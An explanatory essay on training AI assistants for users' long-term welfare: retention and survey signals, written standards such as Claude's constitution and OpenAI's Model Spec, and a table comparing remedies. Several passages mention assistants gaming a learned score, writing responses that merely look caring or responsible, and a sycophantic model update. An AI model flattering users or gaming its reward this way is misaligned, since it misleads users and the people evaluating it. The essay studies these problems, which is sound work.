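A survey could identify this user, because she would report enjoying the conversations less. But people who have left don't answer surveys. Suppose one assistant keeps 60 of its first 100 users and 80% of those are satisfied, while another keeps 90 and 70% are satisfied. The first assistant scores higher on the survey, yet it satisfied 48 of its original 100 users and the second satisfied 63. Considering retention and survey results together corrects that error. It doesn't help when people stay out of habit and have also got used to calling the product worthwhile.

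Both signals are also hard to train on. A person may have a hundred conversations in a month, so whether she returns is weak evidence about the quality of any one reply. Companies can randomly assign people to two versions of an assistant and compare retention a month later, so the slow signals are more useful for deciding which version to release than for teaching an assistant what to write. A company that trains a model to predict survey answers again gets a score for each response, but the assistant can then learn to write whatever raises the predicted score.

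### What the companies have written down

Models can judge responses against a written standard straight away, without waiting for anyone's verdict. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which addresses both reliance and engagement, accepts forms of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection", and gives the example of someone who asks for code and may not want to learn how to write it. The case is different if the person has said she wants to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in her interest.

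The document compares the right kind of engagement to that of a trusted friend, whom we return to because they add something to our lives, not out of compulsion. It says Claude should give appropriate weight to a user's long-term flourishing, and it treats flattery and fostering isolation as corrosive. It also calls moralising disrespectful and says Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives.

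This seems to mean solving the student's homework problem unless she has said, perhaps on Sunday, that she wants to learn. That is close to the long-run view, with her own words as the evidence. Walter would get his conversation, and the assistant would show some concern for whether he has other company. Joan's case is less clear, because the document discourages flattery that isn't in a person's genuine interest but also leaves such decisions to her. The standard draws on several accounts of welfare and relies on the model's judgment to balance them.

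OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company says it intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" rightly leaves room for long sessions that do people good, but it also means that someone has to decide which sessions those are.

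OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* describes a council of outside experts on well-being and, in the product itself, reminders to take a break during long sessions. The model of the potato-chip host suggests why a reminder might help. With moreishness p at 0.9 and the other numbers as before, a user stays for 9 items on average after she has had enough, and the visit leaves her 4 worse off. Suppose that after each item there is a 10% chance of a reminder that makes her stop and think. Moreishness then falls to 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, so she stays for only about 4.3 unwanted items, and the visit leaves her 0.7 better off. She loses nothing while she still has a use for the content, because on reflection she carries on. But the reminder won't help if she learns to dismiss it without reading it.

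### Stated aims and evidence of effect

These documents are evidence of what the companies intend. Anthropic says that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution. The difference can be large. OpenAI had already written in its Model Spec in February 2025 that models should not be sycophantic, two months before it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

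Companies can test whether a model follows its written standard. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports that the company had begun collecting difficult prompts to test how well models follow each principle. A good result would show that responses fit the standard. For it to show that the responses also leave people better off, the standard would have to be right about welfare, and the evaluator would have to be able to recognise, say, healthy reliance in a single conversation.

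Independent research so far offers only indirect evidence on whether written standards help. Cheng and colleagues found that leading models often side with users, but didn't compare models trained with and without a written standard. Sharma and colleagues' data on Claude end in November 2025, before Anthropic published the current constitution. A convincing test would involve training two versions of one model, identical except that one version's standard omits the passages on reliance and engagement, and randomly assigning people to use one of them for a month, as Kirk and colleagues did with models that differed in warmth.

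People also disagree about who should write the standard. Anthropic's staff wrote most of the constitution, with contributions from outsiders and several Claude models. In *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues object that the constitution leaves ethical terms undefined, and they recommend anchoring those terms in human rights law. That would give outsiders a firmer standard to hold the company to, at least against serious abuses. It would do less to settle whether Nadia should hear praise on a Monday evening, and most of the difficulty lies in cases like hers, which no court would consider.

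### Choosing among the remedies

The remedies differ in what they cost, how long they take, what weaknesses training could exploit, and whose idea of welfare they build into the assistant. The ratings in the table are judgments based on how each remedy works, because no study has compared them all on the same requests.

| Remedy | Cost | Delay | What training could exploit | Whose judgment counts |
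|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated hindsight | Low with models, higher with human raters | None | Anything the simulation leaves out, such as a cheaper dishwasher | The evaluator's, based on the world model's predictions |
| Rating after real consequences | High | Days to months | Faulty memory, and replies that make people content with a poor result | The self who looks back |
| Reweighting | Low | None | Biases the judging model can't detect | The judging model's |
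| Rewording the question | Very low | None | Responses that merely look responsible | The person who writes the question, then the rater |
| Retention | Low | Weeks to months | Habit and dependence | The self who keeps coming back |
| Later surveys | Moderate | Weeks | The silence of people who have left | Users who stay and answer |
| Written standards | Low once written | None | Responses that sound caring to the judging model | The authors and the judging model |

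Remedies that don't involve a delay require someone or something to predict what will be good for the user. Those that wait let her report it herself, but they produce too little data to train on alone. A developer could therefore use delayed reports to check immediate ratings. It might ask 1,000 people, a week after a conversation, whether they would still choose the response they got, which would measure the overall share who would to within about 3 percentage points. If the answers agreed with the immediate ratings for coding but not for personal advice, the developer would know that it could rely on immediate ratings for coding but needed delayed reports for personal advice.
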